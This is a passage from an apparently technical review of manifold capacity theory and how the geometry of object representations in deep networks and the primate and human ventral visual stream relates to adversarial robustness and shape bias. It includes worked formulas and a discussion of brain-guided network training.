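The margin $\kappa$ is measured in multiples of the typical spread of the classifier's scores for random points. With no margin, the integral is 1/2, so the capacity is 2 again. With a margin of 1, the capacity falls to about 0.52, so 2,000 units can separate only about 1,040 points. For large margins, the capacity is roughly $1/\kappa^2$.

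### From points to manifolds

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, replaced each point with a whole manifold. Every point on a manifold now has the same label, and the boundary must keep all of them on the correct side. Manifold capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N}$$

where $P$ is the largest number of manifolds that a flat boundary can separate with high probability when each manifold's label is random. A higher capacity means that the same number of units can support decisions about more objects.

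Two extreme cases set limits on $\alpha$. If every manifold shrinks to a point, the capacity is 2, as before. At the other extreme, every manifold extends without end in $D$ directions. The boundary would cut through any manifold that it crossed, so it must run parallel to all of these directions. With $P$ manifolds there are $P \times D$ of them, which leaves $N - PD$ dimensions for separating the manifolds' centres. By Cover's result, the limit is $P = 2(N - PD)$, or

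$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{2}{1 + 2D}$$

With 2,000 units and 100 directions per manifold, the capacity is about 20 manifolds, compared with 4,000 points. The capacity for real objects lies between these two numbers and depends on the size and shape of their manifolds.

### Anchor points, radius and dimension

Usually many flat boundaries can separate the same points, and the theory uses the one with the largest margin. For single points, this boundary depends only on the points closest to it, called support vectors. Chung and his co-authors' theory extends the idea to manifolds, with a single representative point for each. The weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, which is perpendicular to the boundary, is

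$$\mathbf{w} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \lambda_\mu\, y^\mu\, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}^\mu$$

Here $y^\mu$ is the label of manifold $\mu$, and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^\mu$ is its anchor point, which lies on the manifold or in the region it encloses. The weight $\lambda_\mu$ is zero for manifolds far from the boundary and positive for the rest. Replacing every manifold with its anchor point would not move the best boundary.

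The position of an anchor point depends on the other manifolds too. When cats and dogs have different labels, the anchor point of the cat manifold might be close to the view of a cat that most resembles a dog. If the labels change so that the boundary runs between cats and cushions, the anchor point might move to a curled-up cat. Over many arrangements and labellings, each manifold therefore has a whole cloud of anchor points. Chung and colleagues defined its radius $R$ and dimension $D$ from this cloud:

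$$R^2 = \big\langle \|\tilde{s}\|^2 \big\rangle, \qquad D = \big\langle (t \cdot \hat{s})^2 \big\rangle$$

In these formulas, $\tilde{s}$ is the position of the anchor point relative to the manifold's centre, and $\hat{s}$ is the unit vector in the same direction. The random vector $t$ represents the influence of all the other manifolds, and the angle brackets denote an average over many draws of $t$. Lengths are in units of the distance from the origin to the centre, so a radius of 0.5 means the anchor points are typically half that distance from the centre.

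The dimension is the effective number of directions in which the anchor points spread. For a ball with 100 equal axes, it is 100. If a manifold varies mostly along a few axes, its dimension is much lower than its number of axes. In the original study, a small ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long has a dimension of about 14. Another ellipsoid has the proportions of a class of ImageNet photographs in the last layer of GoogLeNet, an older network. It has 1,023 axes but a dimension of about 15. Both dimensions rise if the ellipsoids grow, because the boundary then has to avoid the shorter axes as well.

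### Width and a worked example

A manifold with radius $R$ and dimension $D$ has a width of $R\sqrt{D}$ towards the boundary. The square root appears because $t$ has $D$ components of typical size 1 along the manifold's own directions, so its length there is about $\sqrt{D}$. A ball of radius $R$ therefore extends about $R\sqrt{D}$ towards the boundary, and its centre must be at least that far away.

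This turns the problem for manifolds back into Gardner's problem for points. If the dimension is above about 5, capacity is approximately that of single points with a margin equal to the width, adjusted for the length of the vectors:

$$\alpha \approx \alpha_0\!\left(\frac{R\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}\right)$$

When the width is well above 1, the approximation $\alpha_0 \approx 1/\kappa^2$ simplifies this to

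$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + 1/R^2}{D}$$

The table applies both formulas to a layer with 2,000 units.

| Radius | Dimension | Width | Manifolds, simple formula | Manifolds, fuller formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 | 80 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 3.5 | 200 | 182 |

In the simple formula, halving the dimension always doubles the capacity, but the effect of the radius depends on its size. Halving the radius from 1 to 0.5 multiplies capacity by 2.5, while halving it from 10 to 5 adds only about 3%, because a manifold of either size forces the boundary to run almost parallel to it. The simple formula fails for small manifolds. With a radius of 0.1 and a dimension of 100, it gives 2,020 manifolds, about twice the 1,045 from the fuller formula.

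Dapello and colleagues use width as a summary on the grounds that manifolds of equal width have equal capacity. This holds for small manifolds but is less accurate for large ones. A radius of 0.1 with a dimension of 100 and a radius of 0.2 with a dimension of 25 both give a width of 1, and in both cases 2,000 units can separate roughly 1,050 manifolds. A radius of 1 with a dimension of 100 and a radius of 0.5 with a dimension of 400 both give a width of 10, but 2,000 units can separate about 40 manifolds in the first case and about 25 in the second.

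### Correlations between manifolds

These formulas assume that the manifolds have random positions and orientations. In practice, similar classes cluster together. The usual measure of this is centre correlation, the average over pairs of classes of

$$\rho = \frac{|\mathbf{x}^\mu \cdot \mathbf{x}^\nu|}{\|\mathbf{x}^\mu\|\,\|\mathbf{x}^\nu\|}$$

where $\mathbf{x}^\mu$ and $\mathbf{x}^\nu$ are the centres of two manifolds. The value is 1 if both centres lie along the same line through the origin and 0 if their directions are at right angles. Clustering reduces capacity. If the centres for cats and dogs almost coincide, it is hard for any flat boundary to come between them, and random labels put them on opposite sides half the time.

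Manifolds are also easier to separate when they share the directions in which they vary. Suppose that dimming the light moves the point for every object in the same direction. The boundary then has to run parallel to only that direction, rather than to a different one for each object. In the extreme case of manifolds that extend endlessly along the same 100 directions, 2,000 units could separate 2 × (2,000 − 100) = 3,800 of them, compared with 20 when the directions are unrelated.

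### Measuring capacity in trained networks

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) applied the theory to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They chose 50 ImageNet classes, ran photographs from each class through the networks, and recorded the responses of a fixed random sample of 4,096 units in each layer. Some manifolds were built from all of the roughly 1,000 photographs in a class, and others from only the 10% that AlexNet classified most confidently. To account for the choice of classes, they repeated the analysis with five different sets of 50.

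They estimated capacity in two ways. The first used the theory's formulas, which require uncorrelated class centres, so they removed the components that the centres had in common. For each class they then drew random vectors $t$, computed each vector's anchor point, and averaged the results to get the radius, dimension and capacity.

The second method tested separability directly. They projected the responses onto $n$ random directions, gave the 50 classes random labels, and checked whether a flat boundary could separate the classes by label. They repeated this with other labels and values of $n$ to find the $n$ at which half of the labellings were separable. Capacity is 50 divided by this $n$, so if the classes need 500 directions, it is 0.1. The two methods agreed well. Capacity depended little on the number of units once there were several hundred, which is useful in neuroscience, where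 experimenters can record only a small sample of neurons.

A raw capacity is hard to interpret without a baseline, which shuffling the photographs between classes can provide. With $M$ photographs in each of $P$ classes, the boundary then has to separate $MP$ unrelated points. This is possible up to $MP = 2N$ by Cover's result, so the baseline capacity $P/N$ is $2/M$, or 0.02 with 100 photographs per class.

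At the pixel level, real classes were no easier to separate than shuffled ones. In the last layers, the capacity of the real classes was about ten times the baseline, and most of the increase came near the end of the network. Untrained networks with the same architecture showed hardly any increase, so the increase came mainly from training.

For manifolds of the most confidently classified photographs in AlexNet, the dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. With these rounded values, the simple formula gives a capacity of about 0.019 in the early layers and 0.128 in the last feature layer, nearly a sevenfold increase. The change in dimension accounts for a factor of 4 and the change in radius for a factor of about 1.7. Cohen and colleagues also found that dimension mattered more. They replaced the manifolds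 with balls that had the measured dimensions but the radius found at the pixel layer. These balls had 90% of the full capacity in the early layers and 55% in the last layers.

The improvement was uneven across layers, and dimension rose in some middle layers before it fell. Single operations often improved some measures while worsening others. Setting negative values to zero usually reduced the radius and centre correlation but increased the dimension. Pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small patch, reduced the radius and dimension but usually increased centre correlation. Only combinations of these operations, with trained weights, consistently improved the geometry.

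Cohen and his co-authors also changed the geometry directly. Capacity fell when they enlarged the manifolds around their centres without changing their shape, and it rose, especially in the early layers, when they moved the centres to random positions. These manipulations show that the geometry affects how many manifolds a boundary can separate, but they do not test whether it affects accuracy on corrupted or attacked images.

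### GLUE

The 2018 theory works less well on brain recordings, where the activity of neurons is often correlated. Chou, Arend and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Manifold Capacity Captures Representation Geometry, Correlations, and Task-Efficiency Across Species and Behaviors*, point out that its radius and dimension ignore these correlations. The group's later method, GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), drops the assumptions that correlations between manifolds follow a Gaussian pattern and that labels are random. When Chou and colleagues computed capacities by simulation on neural recordings, GLUE matched the simulated values closely, whereas the earlier theory often missed them. They applied GLUE to more than seven datasets from people, monkeys and mice.

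GLUE's central quantity is the critical number of neurons, $N_{\text{crit}}$. This is the smallest number of random directions onto which an experimenter can project the manifolds and still separate them at least half the time. Capacity is $P/N_{\text{crit}}$. A linear probe, by contrast, can use the best direction in the whole space. Suppose cats and dogs differ along one of 2,000 directions and vary widely along all the others. A probe might still separate them perfectly, but most projections onto a few random directions would lose the difference, so $N_{\text{crit}}$ would be high.

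In the 2026 paper on generalization failures, Chou and colleagues give the formula as

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,\big(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\big)}$$

The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ and effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ again come from anchor points, but now from anchor points that reflect the actual correlations and task. The new term is the effective utility, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, which lies between 0 and 1. Dividing $P$ by both sides shows how GLUE relates to the earlier approximation:

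$$\alpha = \Psi_{\text{eff}}\,\frac{1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}}{D_{\text{eff}}}$$

With a utility of 1, this has the same form as the simple formula. Forty manifolds with a radius of 1 and a dimension of 100 then need 2,000 neurons, as in the table. With a utility of 0.9, they need about 2,220.

Utility measures how efficiently the manifolds have been compressed. As a manifold shrinks, $1 + 1/R^2$ grows without limit, but capacity for random labels cannot exceed 2. Further shrinking eventually adds little capacity, and utility falls towards zero to account for this. For random balls with a radius of 0.1 and a dimension of 100, the simple formula gives a capacity of 1.01 and the fuller one about 0.52, so the utility would be about 0.5. In the ImageNet networks listed in the 2026 paper, utility ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 and effective dimension from about 6 to 13. Even if such values describe a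 network's separability well, they may not predict how it will fail.

### Learning a new class from a few examples

Capacity concerns the boundaries a classifier could draw given the whole of each manifold. But people often recognise a new kind of object after seeing only a few examples. Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky developed a measure for this case in 2022. Their classifier averages the responses to $m$ examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. The boundary between two classes is flat, so this measure also concerns linear separation.

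*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies the theory to images that follow abstract rules. The error rate depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{error} = H(\text{SNR})$$

where $H(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The signal is the distance between the centres of the two classes relative to their radius. The noise comes from the variation among images, both in the few examples and in the new image. It does most harm when images vary along the line that joins the two centres, a problem known as signal-noise overlap.

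If the two classes have the same radius, vary in unrelated directions and have no such overlap, the ratio is approximately

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{d^2}{2}\sqrt{mD}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the centres divided by the radius. $D$ is again an effective number of directions, but it is calculated from the spread of all the images, whereas the dimension in capacity theory is calculated from anchor points. Suppose $d^2$ is 0.2 and there are five examples per class. If $D$ is 20, the ratio is 0.1 × √100 = 1 and the error rate is about 16%. If $D$ is 80, the ratio is 2 and the error rate is about 2%.

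A higher dimension therefore lowers the few-shot error rate, although it reduces capacity when the radius stays the same. Capacity requires every point on a manifold to be on the correct side of the boundary, and each additional direction gives the manifold another way to cross it. The few-shot error rate depends on typical images. If the total spread is fixed, more directions leave less variation along any one of them, including the one that separates the classes.

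Whether a network or brain area has "better geometry" thus depends on the measure. Using the few-shot measure, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris found in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (2024) that accuracy in most network layers varied mainly with dimension and rose with it. Cohen and his co-authors had found that capacity rose mainly because dimension fell. The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks and define dimension differently.

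### What the measurements depend on

All these measures depend on the choice of images as well as the representation. Fifty breeds of dog would probably have a lower capacity than 50 unrelated objects, because their centres are likely to be closer together. Capacity also depends on which photographs are included in each class. In AlexNet, the most confidently classified photographs had a higher capacity than whole classes, partly because they varied less and partly because there were fewer of them.

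Whether the manifolds include damaged images is especially important for research on robustness, because a manifold made only of clean photographs gives no direct information about where the point for a noisy photograph will land. Experimenters can add damaged images to each class or study an exemplar manifold, which consists of slightly altered copies of one image.

The number of images affects the results even when the network does not change. For $M$ random points per class, the theory gives a radius of $\sqrt{\pi - 1}$, or about 1.46, whatever $M$ is. The dimension is

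$$D = \frac{\pi}{2(\pi - 1)}\,M \approx 0.73\,M$$

A class of 100 unrelated points therefore has a dimension of about 73, and a class of 200 has about 147. Putting this radius and dimension into the simple formula gives exactly the shuffled baseline of $2/M$. In AlexNet's early layers, Cohen and his co-authors found radii above 1.4 and dimensions above 80, which are close to what a random collection of images would produce. Comparisons between networks are fair only if they use the same number of images per class or divide by the baseline. Cohen and his co-authors also made smooth manifolds by shifting or distorting a single image, which let them add samples until the capacity stopped changing.

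A large enough sample still doesn't guarantee good performance on new images. The 2018 theory assumes that the manifolds are known and leaves the error on new points from the same manifolds for later work. A linear probe tests this error directly, so measuring capacity does not replace the probe.

Brain recordings add measurement noise. A neuron responds differently each time the same picture appears, which spreads out the points for that picture. The theory behind the AlexNet study assumes that each image always produces the same response and that manifolds have sharp edges. With noisy responses, the manifolds can overlap, and then no flat boundary separates them perfectly. Averaging over repeated presentations reduces the noise, but it may make the manifolds look more separable than they are to a downstream neuron, which has to work with a single response. *Variation in the geometry of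 concept manifolds across human visual cortex* instead trained a network to predict brain activity from images and analysed its noiseless predictions alongside the real recordings. The predictions also cover many more classes than the volunteers had seen, although the results then depend on how well the network imitates the brain.

Random labels are the least realistic part of the original definition. In a real task, such as telling animals from vehicles, it helps if cats and dogs are close together, but the same clustering lowers capacity under random labels. Naming an object is also an unbalanced task, since one class gets a positive label and all the others get a negative one. Such unbalanced labels greatly increase capacity for single points, but Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky found a clear increase for manifolds only when the fraction of positive labels multiplied by the squared radius is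 much less than 1. With 1,000 classes, that product is 0.001 at a radius of 1 and 0.9 at a radius of 30, where most of the advantage is gone.

GLUE avoids the problem by using the labels of the actual task. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) identifies four statistics of neural activity that determine how well a linear readout generalises across tasks that depend on the same underlying variables. According to the Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, lower-dimensional activity works better early in learning such tasks, and higher-dimensional activity works better after more experience.

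## The case that disentangled manifolds make vision robust

### From tangled pixels to tolerance

Even an object seen every day never produces the same image on the retina twice. DiCarlo and Cox treat this variation as the central difficulty of object recognition. About 100 million receptors respond to each glimpse, and about a million nerve cells carry the signal out of the eye. The manifolds of different faces are tangled in the resulting space, which has about a million axes.

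A very complicated rule applied directly to the retina's signals could in principle distinguish the two example faces, Joe and Sam. DiCarlo and Cox see little mathematical difference between using such a rule and using a series of transformations followed by a simple rule. They prefer to think in terms of transformations because this matches the anatomy of the ventral stream, where each area re-represents the previous area's output in roughly 20 milliseconds.

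Once the manifolds are flat and separate, a flat boundary can classify new views correctly. Suppose two familiar views of Joe are on the "Joe" side of the boundary. Every point on the straight line between them is then on that side too. If Joe's manifold is flat, the views in between lie on or near that line, so the boundary classifies them correctly even though Joe has never appeared at those angles. If the manifold is curved, the views in between can fall on the other side of the boundary.

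A population of neurons can flatten an object's manifold without collapsing it. In the textbook picture, an ideal IT neuron responds to Joe regardless of pose, position or size, and a population of such neurons would shrink Joe's manifold to a single point. Real IT neurons are less tolerant, and each responds only to objects in a limited part of the visual field. DiCarlo and Cox simulated 500 neurons with this kind of limited tolerance and found that the manifolds came out flat, separate and aligned with each other, so that a linear readout could recover pose as well as identity. In a simulation of 500 V1 neurons, the manifolds stayed tangled. The IT simulation shows that a population can be tolerant even if none of its neurons is, but it is an illustration rather than evidence about the brain, because the experimenters specified by hand how each neuron responded to identity and pose. Nobody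 knew how to compute such responses from real images.

This argument is about pose, position, size, lighting and clutter. Adversarial perturbations need an extra step, which a simple condition makes clear. Let $m$ be the distance from an image's point to the nearest boundary, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which the network stretches small changes near that image. A perturbation $\tau$ cannot change the label if

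$$L\,\|\tau\| < m$$

If an image's representation lies a distance of 5 from the decision boundary and the image is perturbed by 0.1, a network that amplifies changes by at most a factor of 20 moves the representation by at most 2, so the label cannot change. A network that amplifies them by a factor of 100 can move it by 10, which is enough to cross the boundary. The manifolds of clean photographs can therefore be far apart in a network where small perturbations still easily change the label. Untangling can explain adversarial robustness only if it keeps perturbed images close to the originals as well as keeping different objects apart.

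### Recordings from monkeys

Linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the activity of about 200 neurons in monkey IT, even when the object's position and size changed. DiCarlo and Cox report that more powerful, nonlinear classifiers did not do much better, which suggests that little tangling was left to undo. The same classifiers failed on a V1 population of equal size, although that population was simulated.

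Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance (‘Invariance’) Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared recordings from two brain areas, V4 and IT. IT was much more sensitive than V4 to scrambling that kept many of an image's local statistics but destroyed their arrangement. It was also more tolerant of changes that preserved an object's identity. Both areas encoded natural images about equally well, so IT's advantage did not come from having more information.

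Rust and DiCarlo found that tolerance and selectivity for combinations of features both increased from V4 to IT. The increase in both matters because tolerance alone is easy to achieve. A population that responded identically to every image would be perfectly tolerant but useless for recognition. The scrambling result also resembles a preference for shape, since a cat differs from a patch of fur mainly in how its features are arranged.

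Linear readout from IT also predicts which objects people find hard to recognise. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, measured human performance on 64 recognition tests with thousands of images, and recorded from V4 and IT in monkeys that saw the same images. Learned weighted sums of IT firing rates accurately predicted human performance across the tests. This links the geometry in monkeys to human behaviour, although the tests did not include adversarial images.

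*Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (2023) found that manifold capacity rose along the macaque ventral stream while radius and dimension fell, as also happens through the layers of a network. But the values in IT were closer to those of networks trained without labels than to those of label-trained networks, which had smaller manifolds and higher capacity in their late layers. Adversarial perturbations easily fool standard label-trained networks, so making clean classes as separable as possible cannot fully explain primate robustness. Noise in the recordings may account for part of the difference between IT and the label-trained networks, since it makes IT manifolds look larger.

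For some images, untangling also takes longer than a single pass through the ventral stream. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, showed monkeys images that are difficult for networks. For many of these, a linear readout from IT did not succeed until 150 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. The top layers of standard networks, in which signals only move forward, predicted about 50% of the image-driven variance in the first IT responses, but less than 20% at this later stage. Kar and colleagues concluded that recurrent processing, in which signals loop back within or between areas, is critical for such images.

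### Training networks on human brain responses

Recordings can show that untangling accompanies robust recognition, but not that giving a fragile system the brain's representation would make it more robust. Zhenan Shao, Diane Beck and their collaborators tested this with neural guidance, which trains a network simultaneously to classify images and to match the brain's responses to those images.

The responses came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which volunteers in a 7-tesla MRI scanner looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity. Each scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, here 1.8 millimetres on a side, and an area's response to an image is a list with one number per voxel. Shao and colleagues based their main analysis on the volunteer with the cleanest data, who saw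 9,841 different images, most of them three times.

They chose seven areas. V1, V2 and V4 are early and intermediate stages of visual processing. VO and PHC lie further along the underside of the brain, and PHC overlaps a region that prefers scenes. LO, on the side of the brain, helps process whole shapes. The temporal-occipital area, TO, is in front of LO. It is best known for its sensitivity to motion, but some studies also implicate it in perceiving three-dimensional shape.

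The volunteer had not seen the ImageNet photographs that the networks would train on, so the experimenters had to estimate the responses. For each area, they trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, to predict the recorded response from the image. They used 8,859 images for training and the other 982 for testing. To reduce noise, they averaged the responses to repeated presentations of an image and compressed the voxel responses into fewer numbers, 1,084 for V1. They then froze these "neural predictors", which could estimate the brain's response to any photograph.

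Each guided network was another ResNet-18, with two output layers, or heads. The task head named the object and the neural head reproduced the estimated brain response. Both used the output of the same shared layers, $z_i = f^s(x_i)$ for image $x_i$. Training minimised

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,\ell\big(f^t(z_i),\,y_i\big) + \alpha\,\big\|f^n(z_i) - g(x_i)\big\|_2^2\,\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss for the task head $f^t$ and the correct label $y_i$. The second term is the squared distance between the output of the neural head $f^n$ and the estimated brain response $g(x_i)$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. The experimenters removed the neural head before testing, so the brain data could help only by changing the shared layers.

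The neural head is a single linear layer, so training requires only that the brain response be linearly readable from the network's last shared layer. That layer can also contain other features, including fragile ones. Training doesn't guarantee that the network's manifolds will have the same geometry as the brain's.

Four control networks tested simpler explanations for any gain in robustness.

| Control | Target for the neural head | Explanation it tests |
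|---|---|---|
| None | No neural head | Ordinary training is enough |
| Random | Output of an untrained predictor | Any additional target would help |
| V1-shuffle | Estimated V1 response to a different image | Signals with brain-like statistics would help, even if they don't match the image |
| TO-shuffle | Estimated TO response to a different image | The same, for a later area |

None of these controls gave the network a learned description of the correct image that came from somewhere other than the brain, such as another good network's features. The predictors are themselves networks, so part of the benefit might come from learning from a second network rather than from the brain. This is less likely to explain the differences between brain areas, because all seven predictors had the same architecture and were trained on the same images.

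### Robustness rises with the guiding area

The four controls were about equally easy to fool, and all seven guided networks were harder to fool than any of them. Guidance from V1 and V2 gave similar, modest gains. The gain was larger with V4, larger still with LO, VO and PHC, and largest with TO. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness* that the largest increase in accuracy was 22%.

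The networks classified photographs from 50 ImageNet categories, chosen to resemble the scenes that the volunteer had seen. The main attack was projected gradient descent, and the areas ranked in much the same order under four other attacks. This order also held on CIFAR-100, a collection of very small pictures in 100 classes, although the gains were smaller. Shao and colleagues also froze the guided networks and trained a second component to write captions from their features. The captions withstood attack better when a later area had guided the network, which suggests that the robustness was in the shared representation and not in the classification head. Shao and colleagues (2026) show the ordering across five training runs per condition, so it does not depend on a single run.

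Data quality is a more serious alternative explanation. On average, 43% of the signal in TO reflected the image rather than noise, compared with 29% to 32% in the other six areas. TO might have come first only because its responses were cleaner and easier to predict. When the experimenters repeated the study with the three other volunteers who had completed all the scanning sessions, the exact order varied, but later areas consistently gave larger gains than early ones. V1 and V2 did not catch up even when their signals were clean. Among the later areas, however, cleaner data tended to go with larger gains. The advantage of late areas over early ones is therefore better established than TO's first place.

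Shao (2025), in *Evaluating ventral visual stream contributions to human visual robustness*, interprets the gradual increase as a sign that robustness comes from the transformation across the whole stream, not from any single area. The modest benefit of V1 guidance fits this view, but some of that benefit may come from later areas. An fMRI response builds up over several seconds, so the V1 signal includes activity that later areas have sent back.

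The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because the comparison networks had no dedicated defence against attacks, not even adversarial training, the standard one. The experimenters compared volunteers using values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.007 and 0.011, about two to three brightness steps, which is below the usual four. A ResNet-18 with 50 categories is also very small by current standards, and the gains might be different in a network trained on billions of images. All these tests were adversarial, whereas the original argument for untangling was about changes such as pose and lighting.

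Matching the brain can give a network some robustness to attacks, but adversarial training can evidently do so without making the network more like the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) used classifiers to derive decisions from networks' responses and from neural responses in monkey V4 and IT, then measured how closely the two sets of decisions agreed image by image. Nine adversarially trained networks agreed with the monkeys no better than standard networks did. They had also become much less similar to the standard networks, so adversarial training had changed their representations without bringing them closer to the brain's.

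### Smoothness and shape bias

The stretching factor $L$ has a close counterpart in the neural guidance study. Shao and colleagues measured how steeply the classification loss can change near an image:

$$\max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \big\|\nabla_{\hat{x}}\,\ell(\hat{x}, y)\big\|_2$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\hat{x}}\,\ell$ measures how fast the loss rises when the pixels change, and the formula takes the gradient's largest size within the neighbourhood. A small value means the network is smooth, so an attacker gains little from a small perturbation. Guided networks were smoother than the controls. Guidance from later areas generally produced smoother networks, though V2 networks were slightly less smooth than V1 networks.

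Weight decay is a simpler way to smooth a network than brain guidance. It penalises large weights during training, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change. The experimenters trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, chosen to give about the same range of smoothness as brain guidance. These networks also became more robust as they became smoother.

On cue-conflict images, the control networks mostly followed texture. Guidance shifted the answers towards shape, and the shift was largest with guidance from later areas. Weight decay also raised shape bias somewhat, but less than guidance from later areas did, so smoothness alone doesn't account for the shape bias of the guided networks.

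The two kinds of network also differed in how they responded to transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes perturbations for one network and applies them to another. Perturbations computed for the ordinary network did less damage to guided networks than to weight-decay networks of similar smoothness. Transferred attacks work when networks share the same weaknesses. The ordinary and weight-decay networks had similar representation spaces, while those of the guided networks differed from both. Part of the guided networks' advantage in this test therefore comes from being different from the ordinary network, which is not the same as having well-separated manifolds.

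V2 is an exception to the general pattern. Networks guided by V2 were about as robust as those guided by V1 but made fewer decisions based on shape. Shao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect V2's role in separating regions of different texture. The difference is small and comes from one study, but it means that shape bias and robustness did not increase together at every stage.

### Guidance by manifolds alone

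Besides the geometry of object classes, a brain response reflects colours, layout, the features that an area prefers and how each image differs from the rest. Any of these other properties could make a guided network robust, so the May 2025 version of the neural guidance study, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, tested the manifold explanation more directly.

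Shao and colleagues first looked for untangling in the human brain and found that class manifolds became smaller and easier to separate along the ventral stream. In a talk abstract for *Theory* (2025), a Vision Sciences Society conference session on neural networks, Shao, Zhou and Beck reported that they had applied manifold capacity theory to the 7-tesla recordings and found that both manifold radius and dimension fell along the stream. Networks aligned with the responses of an area also acquired these properties, and the properties predicted how much robustness the networks gained. The linear neural head doesn't force the geometry to carry over, so the explanation could have failed this test.

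This is still a correlation across networks, and the other properties of the brain responses also changed from area to area. The group's next step was manifold guidance, which trains a network to match the brain only at the level of whole classes. Under ordinary neural guidance, the network has to reproduce a particular response to a photograph of a sleeping cat. Under manifold guidance, it can represent that photograph differently, as long as the cat photographs as a group have the right kind of geometry relative to the other classes.

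Manifold guidance also improved robustness, and guidance from later areas again helped more. Of the experiments in this group, this one best supports the manifold explanation, because much of the effect remains without image-by-image targets. Shao and colleagues say that manifold guidance reproduces the hierarchy "qualitatively", and they attribute human robustness to separable manifolds only "in part". Matching individual responses may therefore add something beyond class-level geometry.

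The resolution of fMRI limits what can be inferred about neurons from these measurements. Each voxel here covers almost six cubic millimetres and combines the signals of many neurons. If a voxel's signal is roughly a weighted sum of the activity inside it, then a flat boundary between voxel responses corresponds to a flat boundary between neural responses, but the reverse is not always true. If neurons that prefer cats and neurons that prefer dogs were evenly mixed in every voxel, the neurons could separate cats from dogs perfectly while the voxels showed no difference. One area can therefore look more untangled than another because its neurons are grouped by preference, even if the neurons in both areas separate objects equally well.

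Researchers also disagree about what the human data show. Conwell and Bonner argued that the ventral stream is less like an optimal classifier and more like a store of features for other brain areas to use.

### Why a preference for shape might follow

If untangling produces robustness, it might also explain why robust systems are so often biased towards shape. Shao and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the shape bias of their networks might emerge from a smoother and more disentangled representation. In their 2026 paper, they develop this idea and argue that to separate object manifolds, a system has to emphasise features that differ reliably between objects but stay stable when a single object changes its appearance. An object's coarse shape meets both conditions. Fine texture often varies unpredictably both within and between objects, so it loses influence. On this account, a visual system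 can develop a shape bias without being designed or trained to favour shape.

The idea fits DiCarlo and Cox's 2007 advice to focus on the changes that tangle manifolds instead of on "shape". They gave this advice partly because nobody understood what the dimensions of shape were. They expected it to be much easier to build a system that learned to tolerate those changes while staying sensitive to all other differences.

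A standard result about linear classifiers makes the claim more precise. Suppose that two classes differ on several independent features. The average difference on feature $i$ is $\Delta_i$, and the feature varies within each class with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$. If the variation is Gaussian and the same in both classes, the best flat boundary gives the feature a weight proportional to

$$w_i \propto \frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

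The table applies this to one feature for shape and one for texture, with invented numbers.

| Feature | Difference between classes | Variation within a class | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Texture, when it varies a lot within a class | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Texture, when it is a reliable clue | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Texture, when a random painting supplies it | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Shape gets eight times the weight of texture when texture varies a lot within each class, but texture gets four times the weight of shape when every cat has similar fur and every elephant has similar skin. The same rule produces both boundaries, and each is the best one available for its images. Untangling therefore favours whatever is stable across the images that make up the manifolds, which isn't necessarily shape.

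This explains why networks trained on ImageNet can untangle its classes and still rely on texture, which is often a reliable clue in those photographs. It also explains the effect of Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer indicates the class. People see objects in changing light, at many distances and from many angles, so texture may be a less stable clue for them than it is in web photographs.

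The guided networks provide some evidence for this account. They trained on the same 50 categories of photographs as the control networks, with textures intact, yet based more of their decisions on shape. The extra pressure towards shape must have come from the brain responses, and it grew along the stream, as did the separability of the manifolds. In their 2026 test of spatial frequencies, Shao and colleagues also concluded that another preference of these networks was probably a by-product of more human-like representations.

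But shape bias could instead cause the untangling. If a system relies on shape for some other reason, two cats with different fur will produce similar responses, making the cat manifold more compact. Under both accounts, shape bias and separability should increase together from V1 to TO, so the ordering of the guided networks is not evidence for one over the other.

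## Does the shape-bias score measure reliance on shape?

### Preferring a cue and needing it

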